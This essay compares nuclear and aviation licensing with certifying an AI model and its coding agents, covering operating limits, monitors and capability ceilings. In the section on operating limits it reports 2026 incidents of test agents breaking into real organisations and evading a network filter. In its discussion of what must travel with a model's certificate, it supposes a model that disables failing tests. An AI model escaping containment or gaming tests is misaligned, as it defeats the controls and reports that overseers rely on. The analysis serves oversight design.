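The British arrangement would suit AI better if the first premise were weak. A regulator could give its opinion of M without promising to treat it as final, and could put most of the legal duties on the company running B or C. That company would then need enough access to M to understand its risks. An electricity company can obtain detailed drawings and analyses of its reactor, but a business that uses M through an online service may know little about how the developer trained or tested it.

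### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. It set an 18-month limit for decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors and called for final versions of the revised rules by November 2026.

The NRC also extended the life of new and existing design certificates from 15 years to 40, in a rule that was due to take effect on 15 September 2025. The AP1000's certificate, which had already been extended to 20 years, now runs until February 2046, according to Westinghouse. The NRC said the change would give designers more time to gather operating experience before seeking renewal (World Nuclear News, *Westinghouse welcomes NRC's licensing extension*). Two commenters opposed the rule, but the agency decided that their objections did not meet its test for withdrawing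 it (NRC, 2025).

A forty-year term may be reasonable for a reactor, since its owner can run it that long and reactor designs change slowly, but it would make little sense for M, which its developer might replace within a year.

A third licensing route, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Congress had asked for it in 2019 because many newer designs did not fit Parts 50 and 52, which mostly suited large water-cooled reactors. Part 53 specifies less about what equipment to use and gives designers more freedom to show how they will meet a safety goal. It is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the older routes remain open.

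Part 53 keeps the main features of Part 52. Certificates last 40 years, the NRC can reopen a certified design only on listed grounds, and the holder of a combined licence may not operate the plant until the NRC finds that it meets the acceptance criteria. The NRC has also proposed letting applicants rely on earlier design authorisations and testing by the Departments of Energy and War, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

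## Operating limits that tie use to the approved design

The fifth premise is that limits set when a regulator approves a design can bind whoever uses it later. In aviation and nuclear power, the law requires operators to follow these limits, and regular tests and automatic protection back up many of them. An AI regulator could write similar limits for a deployed agent but would find it harder to make sure they worked.

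### Flight manuals and broken equipment

An airliner's flight manual contains limits that the FAA approved along with the design. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating limitations* (2014) requires the manufacturer to clearly separate the approved parts of the manual from the rest, so a pilot can tell a binding limit from the manufacturer's advice. One of these limits is the maximum operating speed. Under the 2025 text of *Operating limitations*, the manual must state that pilots may not deliberately exceed this speed in climb, cruise or descent unless authorised for a flight test or pilot training.

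A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*, requires anyone operating a civil aircraft to comply with the limits in its approved manual. The FAA can therefore approve a speed limit once for everyone who flies that type of aircraft, instead of writing it into each airline's permission. The aircraft can physically go faster, so compliance depends on pilots, who can lose their licences if they ignore the limit.

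The FAA also has to allow for broken equipment, since some of an airliner's thousands of parts are often out of order. For each aircraft type, it publishes a master minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order and the conditions for flying without them. An airline uses this list to write one for its own fleet and routes, with procedures for its crews and mechanics, and the FAA approves the result. The airline's list can be stricter than the master list but not more lenient. Most items have a repair deadline, commonly three, ten or 120 days.

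An AI regulator could write a similar master list for M's safeguards. It might let an agent run for an hour without its activity log, as long as a person still approves every change. The operator of B, the supervised coding agent, could adopt the one-hour limit or set a shorter one. The operator of C, the unattended agent, could not use the exception, because nobody approves C's changes.

### Technical specifications for reactors

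A US reactor's operating limits, called technical specifications, are part of its licence and come from the safety analysis. In an example from the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), so the plant's specifications would set that pressure as the limit.

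The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* also requires a designer seeking a certificate to propose generic specifications for the part of the plant that the certificate will cover, so the limits exist before the design has a buyer. The AP1000's generic specifications, for example, include a coolant pressure limit of 2,733.5 psig (NRC (2014)). Part 53, the newest licensing route, also requires operating limits.

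The rule divides the specifications into several kinds, and each has a plausible counterpart for an AI agent.

| Kind of specification | At a reactor | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The highest pressure the coolant system may reach | A result the agent must never cause, such as a change to another company's systems |
| Safety system setting | The point at which automatic protection acts | The spending or running time at which software stops the agent |
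| Limiting condition for operation | Equipment that must work for the plant to keep running | An approval step, network filter and monitor that must work for the agent to keep running |
| Surveillance requirement | Regular tests, calibration and inspection | Regular attempts to get past the filter and the approval step |
| Design feature | Materials and layout that affect safety | The version of the model and scaffold, and the list of permitted tools |
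| Administrative control | Management, procedures, records and reports | A named person in charge, stored logs and incident reports |

A plant that exceeds a safety limit must shut down, and it may not restart until the NRC authorises it. A plant that does not meet a limiting condition must shut down or follow the repair steps in its specifications.

The NRC uses four criteria to decide what needs a limiting condition. They cover instruments that detect serious deterioration of the coolant system's pressure boundary, starting conditions assumed in the accident analysis, equipment that limits an accident's effects, and anything that experience or risk assessment has shown to matter for public safety. The second would be especially useful for AI. If a developer argued that M was safe because a filter would block its network traffic, the licence for any agent built on M would have to require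 a working filter.

### How long a plant may run with a broken generator

The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), a template for plants with Westinghouse reactors, shows how a limiting condition works. A running plant must have two connections to the outside grid and two diesel generators to power its safety equipment. If some of these fail, the operator has a limited time to repair them.

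| What has failed | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| One diesel generator | 72 hours |
| One diesel generator and one grid connection | 12 hours |
| Both diesel generators | 2 hours |
| Three or more sources | None |

Suppose one generator fails. The clock normally starts when a senior licensed operator determines that the plant no longer meets the condition. Staff must then do the following:

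1. Within an hour, and every eight hours after that, they check that the grid connections are available.
2. Within 24 hours, they either establish that the fault does not also affect the other generator or start that generator to test it.
3. Within 72 hours, they repair the broken generator.
4. If they miss that deadline, they stop the nuclear chain reaction within six hours and bring the plant to a cooler shutdown state within twelve.

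The plant can keep running for a while because the other generator could still supply the safety equipment. The plant could not cope if that generator also failed, so allowing time for repairs temporarily relaxes the rule that no single failure may disable a safety function (NRC). The plant is allowed two hours even when both generators are out because shutting down a reactor immediately carries its own risk, which the NRC weighs against the risk of running without backup power.

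Regular tests check that the generators would work when needed. The template suggests starting each one every 31 days and running it for at least 24 hours every 18 months. A plant that misses a test must normally treat the equipment as failed, although it can get a short extension if it has good reason to expect a pass. An AI regulator could copy this rule, so that C would have to stop if nobody had recently tested its network filter.

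Repair times in the template can vary by plant. One plant's specifications allow seven days for a broken generator, and 14 if it is out of service only because staff are cleaning and coating its fuel tank (NRC). Under an approved programme, a plant can also use its own risk assessment to calculate a longer time, up to 30 days. An airline may only make the FAA's master list stricter, whereas a reactor owner can get a more lenient limit if it persuades the NRC.

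### The margin below a safety limit

An operator running a plant at a safety limit would have no time to correct a mistake. US rules therefore require automatic protection to act early enough to keep the plant within the limit. In the Westinghouse template, the limit for coolant pressure is 2,735 psig. Safety valves at a typical plant open at 2,485 psig, which leaves a margin of 250 psi. A valve is allowed to open at up to 3 per cent above that setting, or about 2,560 psig, which still leaves about 175 psi.

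The instruments also have margins, because their readings can drift. In the template, emergency cooling starts when the pressure in one part of the coolant system falls to 1,850 psig. If a test shows that cooling would not start until the pressure fell below 1,839 psig, the instrument is outside its permitted range.

An AI operator could set margins for anything it can count. If C must never spend more than $200 in a night, the scaffold could warn staff at $120 and stop C at $160, and the payment provider could refuse anything over $200. Access to a password allows no margin, because the agent either has the password or does not. For limits like that, the operator would need a second, independent barrier. For instance, C might have no password for the customer database, and the database might also reject connections from C's computer.

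Setting the safety limit would be harder. Engineers can calculate the pressure a pipe will withstand, but nobody has a comparable formula for how much network access M can safely have. The safe amount would depend on M's abilities, so the fifth premise relies partly on the first.

### Departing from the limits in an emergency

In both industries, people may break the limits in an emergency. A US pilot who faces an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action may depart from the operating rules as far as needed to deal with it. A reactor's staff may depart from its specifications if they must act at once to protect the public and see no permitted action that would protect the public equally well. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a plant with a combined licence can use this exception only after the NRC has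 found that the plant meets its acceptance criteria.

AI operators would sometimes need a similar exception. For example, staff might want an agent to repair a failing hospital system over a network connection that the agent's licence forbids. The licence could let a named person decide whether to allow the exception, and that person would have to record the reason and report it. The agent should not make this decision, because if it could declare an emergency, it could exempt itself from any limit.

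### A set of limits for B and C

Suppose M's certificate allows an agent to work without human approval only if its network access is limited to a fixed list of internet addresses. A regulator would then have to refuse C as first described, because it has open network access. The table gives possible limits for B and for a narrower version of C that could qualify. The figures are illustrative.

| Subject | B, the supervised agent | C, the unattended agent |
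|---|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | The certified copy of M and one named version of the scaffold | The same |
| Tools | Read and edit one repository and run its tests | The same, plus download software packages |
| Network | None | Downloads from listed addresses only |
| Human approval | A developer approves every merge | A person approves any change to passwords, payments or the agent's own permissions; other changes need only pass automatic tests |
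| Money and time | $50 and two hours per task | $200 and eight hours per night |
| Log | Every command, in storage the agent cannot alter | The same, with an automatic monitor reading it |
| If the log or monitor fails | Finish the current task within an hour | Stop within one minute |
| Tests of the limits | Each week, staff attempt an unapproved merge | Before each run, software tries a forbidden address and triggers the emergency stop |
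| Emergency departure | The engineer on duty, with a written reason | The same |

The response to a failed log follows the same reasoning as the repair times for diesel generators. B can continue for a while because a developer still approves its merges, but C has to stop because it has no such safeguard. Stopping a coding agent is usually much safer than stopping a reactor, so a regulator could allow little or no time for repairs. An agent halfway through moving a database might be an exception, since it would first have to reach a point where it could stop without losing data.

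The NRC's experience suggests that each operator should not write such a table from scratch. Early reactors each had their own specifications, which varied widely in content and in how plant staff and inspectors interpreted them. In the 1970s the NRC began to write a standard set for each type of reactor. Now, once the NRC approves a change to the standard text, a plant that wants the same change can cite that approval and get its own request approved much faster. Standard limits for coding agents could speed up reviews in the same way, which would help with the fourth premise.

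### Limits on paper and limits in software

The operator could write down any limit in the table without technically enforcing it. For example, it could instruct C in its prompt to use only the listed addresses, and tell its staff not to change that instruction. C could still reach other addresses if it ignored or misread the instruction. If C's computer has no route to any other address and C cannot change the routing, the limit holds whatever C tries.

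Aviation relies on trained pilots to keep to some limits that no machine enforces, such as the maximum speed. C has no pilot, so its operator would have to enforce the important limits in software that C cannot alter.

That would bind the agent but not necessarily the operator, who could open the network connection an hour after an inspection. The regulator would need either a record that the operator could not edit or another company that controlled the limit. For example, if M's developer ran M on its own computers, the developer could refuse to run M in a configuration whose monitor had stopped reporting.

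In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose an operational envelope, a set of limits for agents that companies use in fields such as banking and healthcare. The envelope specifies the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and one of four levels of autonomy. In their example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a suspicious transaction or file a report with the authorities, but it may not approve a loan or tell the suspect about the report.

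The envelope covers an agent's professional duties better than the table for B and C does, but it does not separately address spending, running time or what happens when a safeguard fails. It would come with a certificate that would become invalid after any change to the agent's code, its model or the formal description of its field, much like the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues suggest.

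To get the certificate, an agent would have to pass 95 per cent of its test scenarios, or 80 per cent if a person with the right authority also approved it. An agent could therefore pass even if it broke, in a few scenarios, a property that must always hold. The tests may also miss many requirements. Tuan and Sanyal aim to cover at least 95 per cent of the applicable regulatory requirements, but in their pilot study the scenarios from their method covered 48 per cent of a list of 125 requirements.

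They do propose to enforce the certificate in software. A gate would block any agent that failed its tests, and the application's code could not bypass it because it would sit in the infrastructure beneath the application. They report that this gate caught a fault at a Vietnamese bank, where a badly configured rule had removed the accents from customers' names and made an agent miss two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the gate as a proposed design. It would also operate only in live use, not during development or testing.

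Several incidents in 2026 show why that exception is risky. In July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests in misconfigured environments. The earliest test was in April. Also in July, OpenAI found that agents that should have been isolated during a cybersecurity test had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet address lookups and queried an outside chatbot.

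The cybersecurity tests differ from ordinary use because the evaluators wanted the models to attack something. A coding agent with a routine task has less reason to probe its surroundings. But the developers had intended to keep these agents away from real organisations, and they know far more about their models than most businesses that would run B or C. A licence that merely stated "no network access" would have been wrong about what the agents could reach, even though it matched the developers' intentions.

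Testing the limits before each run, as the table requires for C, would probably catch a connection left open by mistake. It would be less reliable against an agent that found an unexpected way around a filter, since staff can only test the routes they have thought of. The NRC can rely more on a test of a reactor's coolant valve than an AI regulator could on a test of C's filter, because an agent, unlike coolant, can look for a way around a barrier.

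## When the two approvals fail to meet: the 737 MAX and Three Mile Island

An operating limit helps only if the people who approve and carry out the operation know what the design does. Before two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, the FAA officials who set pilot training did not know how powerful one of the plane's automatic systems had become. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, engineers at the reactor's supplier knew that operators might mishandle a stuck valve, but nobody warned the plant's staff.

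### What the automatic trim system did

The 737 MAX is a late version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat differently from the old ones and made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked as follows:

1. A sensor near the nose measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air.
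2. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots.
3. If the pilots brought the nose back up and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could push it down again.
4. To stop it for good, the pilots had to cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches.

Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight, so one faulty sensor could push the nose down again and again. Boeing had built a safer version for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots switch it off by pulling back on the stick, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

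Boeing accepted a single sensor on the MAX because it expected pilots to deal with a failure. In its hazard assessment, it assumed they would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that Boeing told the FAA, and no rule required the company to do so.

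The four-second assumption was also doubtful because a faulty sensor sets off several other warnings. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to all of them at once.

### What the training board did not know

MCAS was originally meant for rare conditions. It activated only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS activate at lower speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

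Two managers approved this redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

The FAA's Flight Standardization Board decides what training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the removal of information about MCAS left the board "not fully aware" of the system and unable to judge training needs properly. Boeing had also failed to update some certification documents as MCAS changed.

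Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. This is consistent with the review team's account, because the FAA staff who heard about the change were not necessarily the ones deciding on training. The team noted that pilots who work on certification and pilots who evaluate airline operations may know little about each other's fields.

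Boeing also had a financial reason to limit pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, and Southwest had 200 on firm order. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and more training.

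The company's chief executive later defended the omission by saying that a manual should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, not every system detail. That is a reasonable aim, since a longer manual can make important information harder to find. By that standard, pilots needed to know about MCAS, because its safety case depended on what they would do when it failed.

A similar problem affected the alert that was meant to show when the two sensors disagreed. It was part of the approved design, but because of a software error it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the MAX fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. A year after the discovery, it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. A pilot who read the manual could have taken the absence of an alert to mean that the sensors agreed.

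### Delegated certification

Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer review designs on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. By November 2016, four months before it certified the MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It at first kept the safety assessments that covered MCAS, but handed their final approval to Boeing in the last few months before certification.

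At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. One had asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS misfire. In a 2016 survey of the employees who acted for the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

Delegation is common around the world, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. But it found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few staff to stay involved, and that some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of important parts of the aircraft. A regulator for AI would probably face the same shortage, because the people who know most about model M work for its developer. The regulator could let some of them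 run tests, but it would need enough experts of its own to notice when a result was missing.

### Two crashes and a new law

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing what had worked. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

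The FAA ordered a change to the flight manual on 7 November, and three days later Boeing sent airlines a message explaining MCAS. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, also after a false sensor reading. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. It came four months after Boeing's message, so telling operators about the hazard was not enough to make the aircraft safe.

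The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. It lifted the order on 18 November 2020, once Boeing had changed the software and the agency had settled on new pilot training that included simulator sessions. FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the power MCAS had over the stabiliser among the safety issues in the agency's review.

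After the first crash, an FAA draft review had found gaps in what Boeing told the agency but no breach of its rules. Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Four of its provisions deal with the failures described here:

- A manufacturer must give the FAA details of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. It must also report later design changes and new findings that materially alter what it submitted.
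- Manuals must describe these systems and explain what the crew should do if they misbehave.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical new design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.
- The FAA must approve the individuals at a manufacturer who act on its behalf.

The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the company and the agency's inspectors do in alternate weeks.

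### Three Mile Island and the warning from Ohio

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the supplier and the regulator had learned something about how operators would react to a fault but did not pass it on. Unlike in the 737 MAX case, nobody had secretly made the equipment more powerful. The main account comes from the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure in the reactor's coolant system rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

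Emergency pumps began replacing the lost water. The operators then sharply reduced the pumps' flow because an instrument showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure. They had been trained not to let this tank fill completely. But with the valve open, the level in the tank could rise while the reactor was losing water. More than two hours passed before someone closed a backup valve, and about half the core melted. The commission found that little radiation reached the public and that the main health effect was mental stress.

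Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there drew the same wrong conclusion from the water level and also cut back the emergency cooling. The fuel was not damaged, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes.

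Both the supplier and the NRC investigated. In early 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that the same event at full power would quite possibly uncover the core. Three Mile Island was running at 97 per cent of full power when its valve stuck. The engineer had proposed clearer instructions for operators, but other staff raised a technical question about them that the company had not settled by the time of the accident. An NRC official also wrote about the likely operator error in January 1978, but the agency did not alert other plants.

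The Three Mile Island reactor had no separate design certificate, because the NRC had licensed the plant under the older Part 50 route. So a single licensing process does not prevent this kind of failure, because the supplier, the regulator and the operator are still different organisations. After the accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which shares lessons from incidents among plants, and the NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience.

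### What would have to travel with M's certificate

The fifth premise is that first-stage limits can bind the second stage. For this to hold, whoever licenses or runs configuration B, the supervised coding agent, would need to know both the limits and the assumptions behind the certificate about the people involved.

| What people needed to know | How the information was lost | A counterpart for M |
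|---|---|---|
| How powerful the system had become | An FAA official approved a change to the manual without knowing of the redesign | A new version of M makes much larger changes to code in one step |
| How fast people had to react | Boeing kept an alarming test result inside the company | Reviewers often miss a harmful change if they have only two minutes |
| Whether a safeguard worked | Boeing's manual described an alert that did not function | The activity monitor cannot read the output of one tool |
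| What had nearly gone wrong elsewhere | The supplier and the NRC studied Davis-Besse but did not warn other plants | M disables failing tests instead of fixing the code |

Suppose a regulator certifies M on the assumption that a developer who approves merges will catch most bad changes. M's maker then releases a version that rewrites 40 files at a time instead of two. B still has its approval step and its operator complies with the licence, but the developer can no longer check the work properly. The maker would have to tell the licensing authority and every operator of B before replacing the old version. An operator that could not adapt in time would have to keep the old version or stop running B.

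Operators would also need to learn of incidents at other operators. If M disabled a failing test in B, the reviewer might notice and correct it, much as the low power at Davis-Besse limited the harm there. The same behaviour in C, the unattended agent, could put a serious fault into the main code overnight, so C's operator would need to hear about the incident even though B had suffered no damage. Some AI laws already require developers to give information to businesses that build on their models, but a document handed over at the start would not have covered Davis-Besse or the MCAS redesign.

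Even prompt notice has limits. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that designers remove hazards where they can and rely as little as possible on pilots to manage them. For M, that would mean having software block harmful merges, as well as warning reviewers to look for them.

### What the safety records can show

Defenders can reply that these regimes have made flying and nuclear power very safe, and that a few failures should not discredit them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review itself credited FAA certification with a major role in achieving a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of flight. In some respects, 2025 was worse. A collision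 between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people in January, and the crash of an Air India 787 killed 260 in June.

These figures show that a system with two approvals can be very safe, but not how much of the safety comes from having two. Engines, cockpit warnings, simulators, air traffic control and accident investigation have all improved over the same decades. There is also no good comparison group, because every major aviation country approves both aircraft designs and airlines. The Washington collision counts in the accident totals, but it has little to do with whether the airliner's design approval and the airline's certificate matched.

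The nuclear record is harder to interpret because serious accidents are rare. US power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another core meltdown. If accidents happened independently and at a constant rate, this record would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate as high as about one per 1,300 reactor-years (3 / 4,000). Outside the United States, the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 released far more radiation than Three Mile Island.

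Almost all of that US experience also comes from plants licensed under Part 50. Vogtle 3 and 4, which used a certified design, have fewer than six reactor-years of commercial operation between them.

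## What it would mean to certify an AI model's capability ceiling

A regulator that certified a capability ceiling for model M would be claiming that no configuration in some class exceeds it. ETOPS provides little support for the first premise, that testing M once can justify such a claim.

### The best result found and the best result possible

Let K be a class of configurations, such as every scaffold that gives M a command line and up to ten million tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word). Let P(M, c) be the share of a set of tasks that M completes in configuration c. M's capability ceiling for the class is then

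C(M, K) = the maximum of P(M, c) over every c in K.

Evaluators can try only some of these configurations. If they try c₁ to cₙ, the best result available to them is

L = the largest of P(M, c₁), …, P(M, cₙ).

L cannot exceed C(M, K), so it is a lower bound on the ceiling. Testing a new configuration can raise L or leave it unchanged, but the successes do not show how much a better scaffold would raise it. Luck can also distort the measured value of L. Evaluators can correct for that by repeating their runs, but this does not account for configurations they never tried. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes elicitation as enlarging an inner region of observed abilities, and proposes that evaluators report the gap between that region and an outer boundary. Evaluators need a further argument about the model to establish the outer boundary.

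The choice of K matters a great deal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks with far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, although the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, nearly doubling the budget to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

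McFadyen and colleagues warn against treating a flat curve like the last one as evidence of a ceiling, because a different scaffold or a different way of using the same tokens might still improve performance. They deliberately chose simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound.

A model's measured capability also depends on its scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files, under three scaffolds: a plain loop of reasoning and acting, and two with separate planning steps. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's scores under the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points when runs affected by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The plain loop also had somewhat different tools, so the scaffold's structure may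 not explain the whole gap. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this, so a regulator should not assume that the problem will shrink as models improve.

K must also state how much further training it allows. If a user may train M without limit, they can turn it into a different model, and a ceiling for M means very little. M's developer can restrict further training if it keeps the weights on its own computers, but not once the weights are public.

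### Three certificates that look alike

People could use the word "ceiling" for three different documents.

| Certificate | What it might say about M | What it would take to contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| A measured level | M broke into 4 of 50 test networks with this scaffold and this token budget | A mistake in the test or the report |
| A claim of inability | M cannot break into a well-defended network in any configuration of class K | One configuration in K that does it reliably |
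| A permission with a limit | No operator may give M access to a network it does not own | Nothing M can do; an operator can only breach it |

The measured level is the easiest to defend and the least informative. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it includes how the testers elicited those abilities. A regulator that certified "8 per cent on the network test" would be certifying only how M performs with one scaffold.

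The permission is closest to aviation practice. The 777's 330-minute diversion limit and a reactor's maximum coolant pressure are both limits of this kind. Such a limit can bind an operator even if nobody knows M's true ceiling, but to set it safely the regulator still needs some evidence of M's abilities.

Only the claim of inability describes a ceiling as the first premise uses the term. The rest of this section covers how much of that claim tests can support.

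### What 59 failures establish

Suppose evaluators have M attack a well-defended test network 59 times in one configuration, and every attack fails. If M's true success rate in that configuration were p, the chance of 59 failures in a row would be (1 − p)⁵⁹. For p = 5 per cent, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. The evaluators can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 5 per cent.

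Engineers use the same calculation to plan tests of reliable equipment. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes experiments designed to certify a stated reliability at a stated confidence if nothing fails. The rule of three approximates the 95 per cent upper bound on an event's probability as 3/n after n trials without the event.

An upper bound of 5 per cent is weak assurance for a model that will be run thousands of times, because it allows for about 500 successful break-ins in 10,000 runs. If the true rate were one in a thousand, evaluators would see no successes in 59 trials about 94 per cent of the time, but 10,000 runs would produce about ten. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, they would need nearly 30,000 trials without a success.

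The bound also applies to only one task at a time. Suppose M could do each of twenty forbidden tasks 5 per cent of the time. If evaluators ran 59 trials of each task, the chance of seeing no success on at least one task would be about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, they would need 117 trials of each. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) treats this as a general problem in safety certification, where engineers watch for many possible failures, most of which never occur in the sample.

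Developers already publish zeros of this sort. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, went beyond its authorised target in 0 per cent of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, but the same arithmetic applies. A headline figure of 0 per cent does not show how many trials were run, yet the upper bound on the true rate is about a hundred times higher after 60 trials than after 6,000.

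This arithmetic does not apply to an untested scaffold. The 59 trials sample M's behaviour in one configuration, and p can be quite different in another. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In an early test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. More trials with the first scaffold would have made the 5 per cent estimate more precise, but would not have shown what the model could do with the second.

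### Two measurements from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, from the foundation that runs the test:

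- In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 62.7 per cent.
- In the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, the system preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Its best score was 99.9 per cent.

The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness, 34 points above its best score in the first harness.

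OpenAI had run into the same effect in July with its model GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in the official harness and 38.3 per cent after the company's researchers turned on two settings that ordinary customers can use. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure and in selling the interface that produces it. ARC Prize still treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models, and it probably is.

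A ceiling has to cover what customers could do with the model, so the second harness is the relevant one here. If a regulator had tested Astra only in the first harness and certified that it could not exceed 75 per cent, any business using OpenAI's own settings might have disproved that. The 99.9 per cent score does not establish a ceiling either, because a test cannot measure further ability once a model is close to the maximum score.

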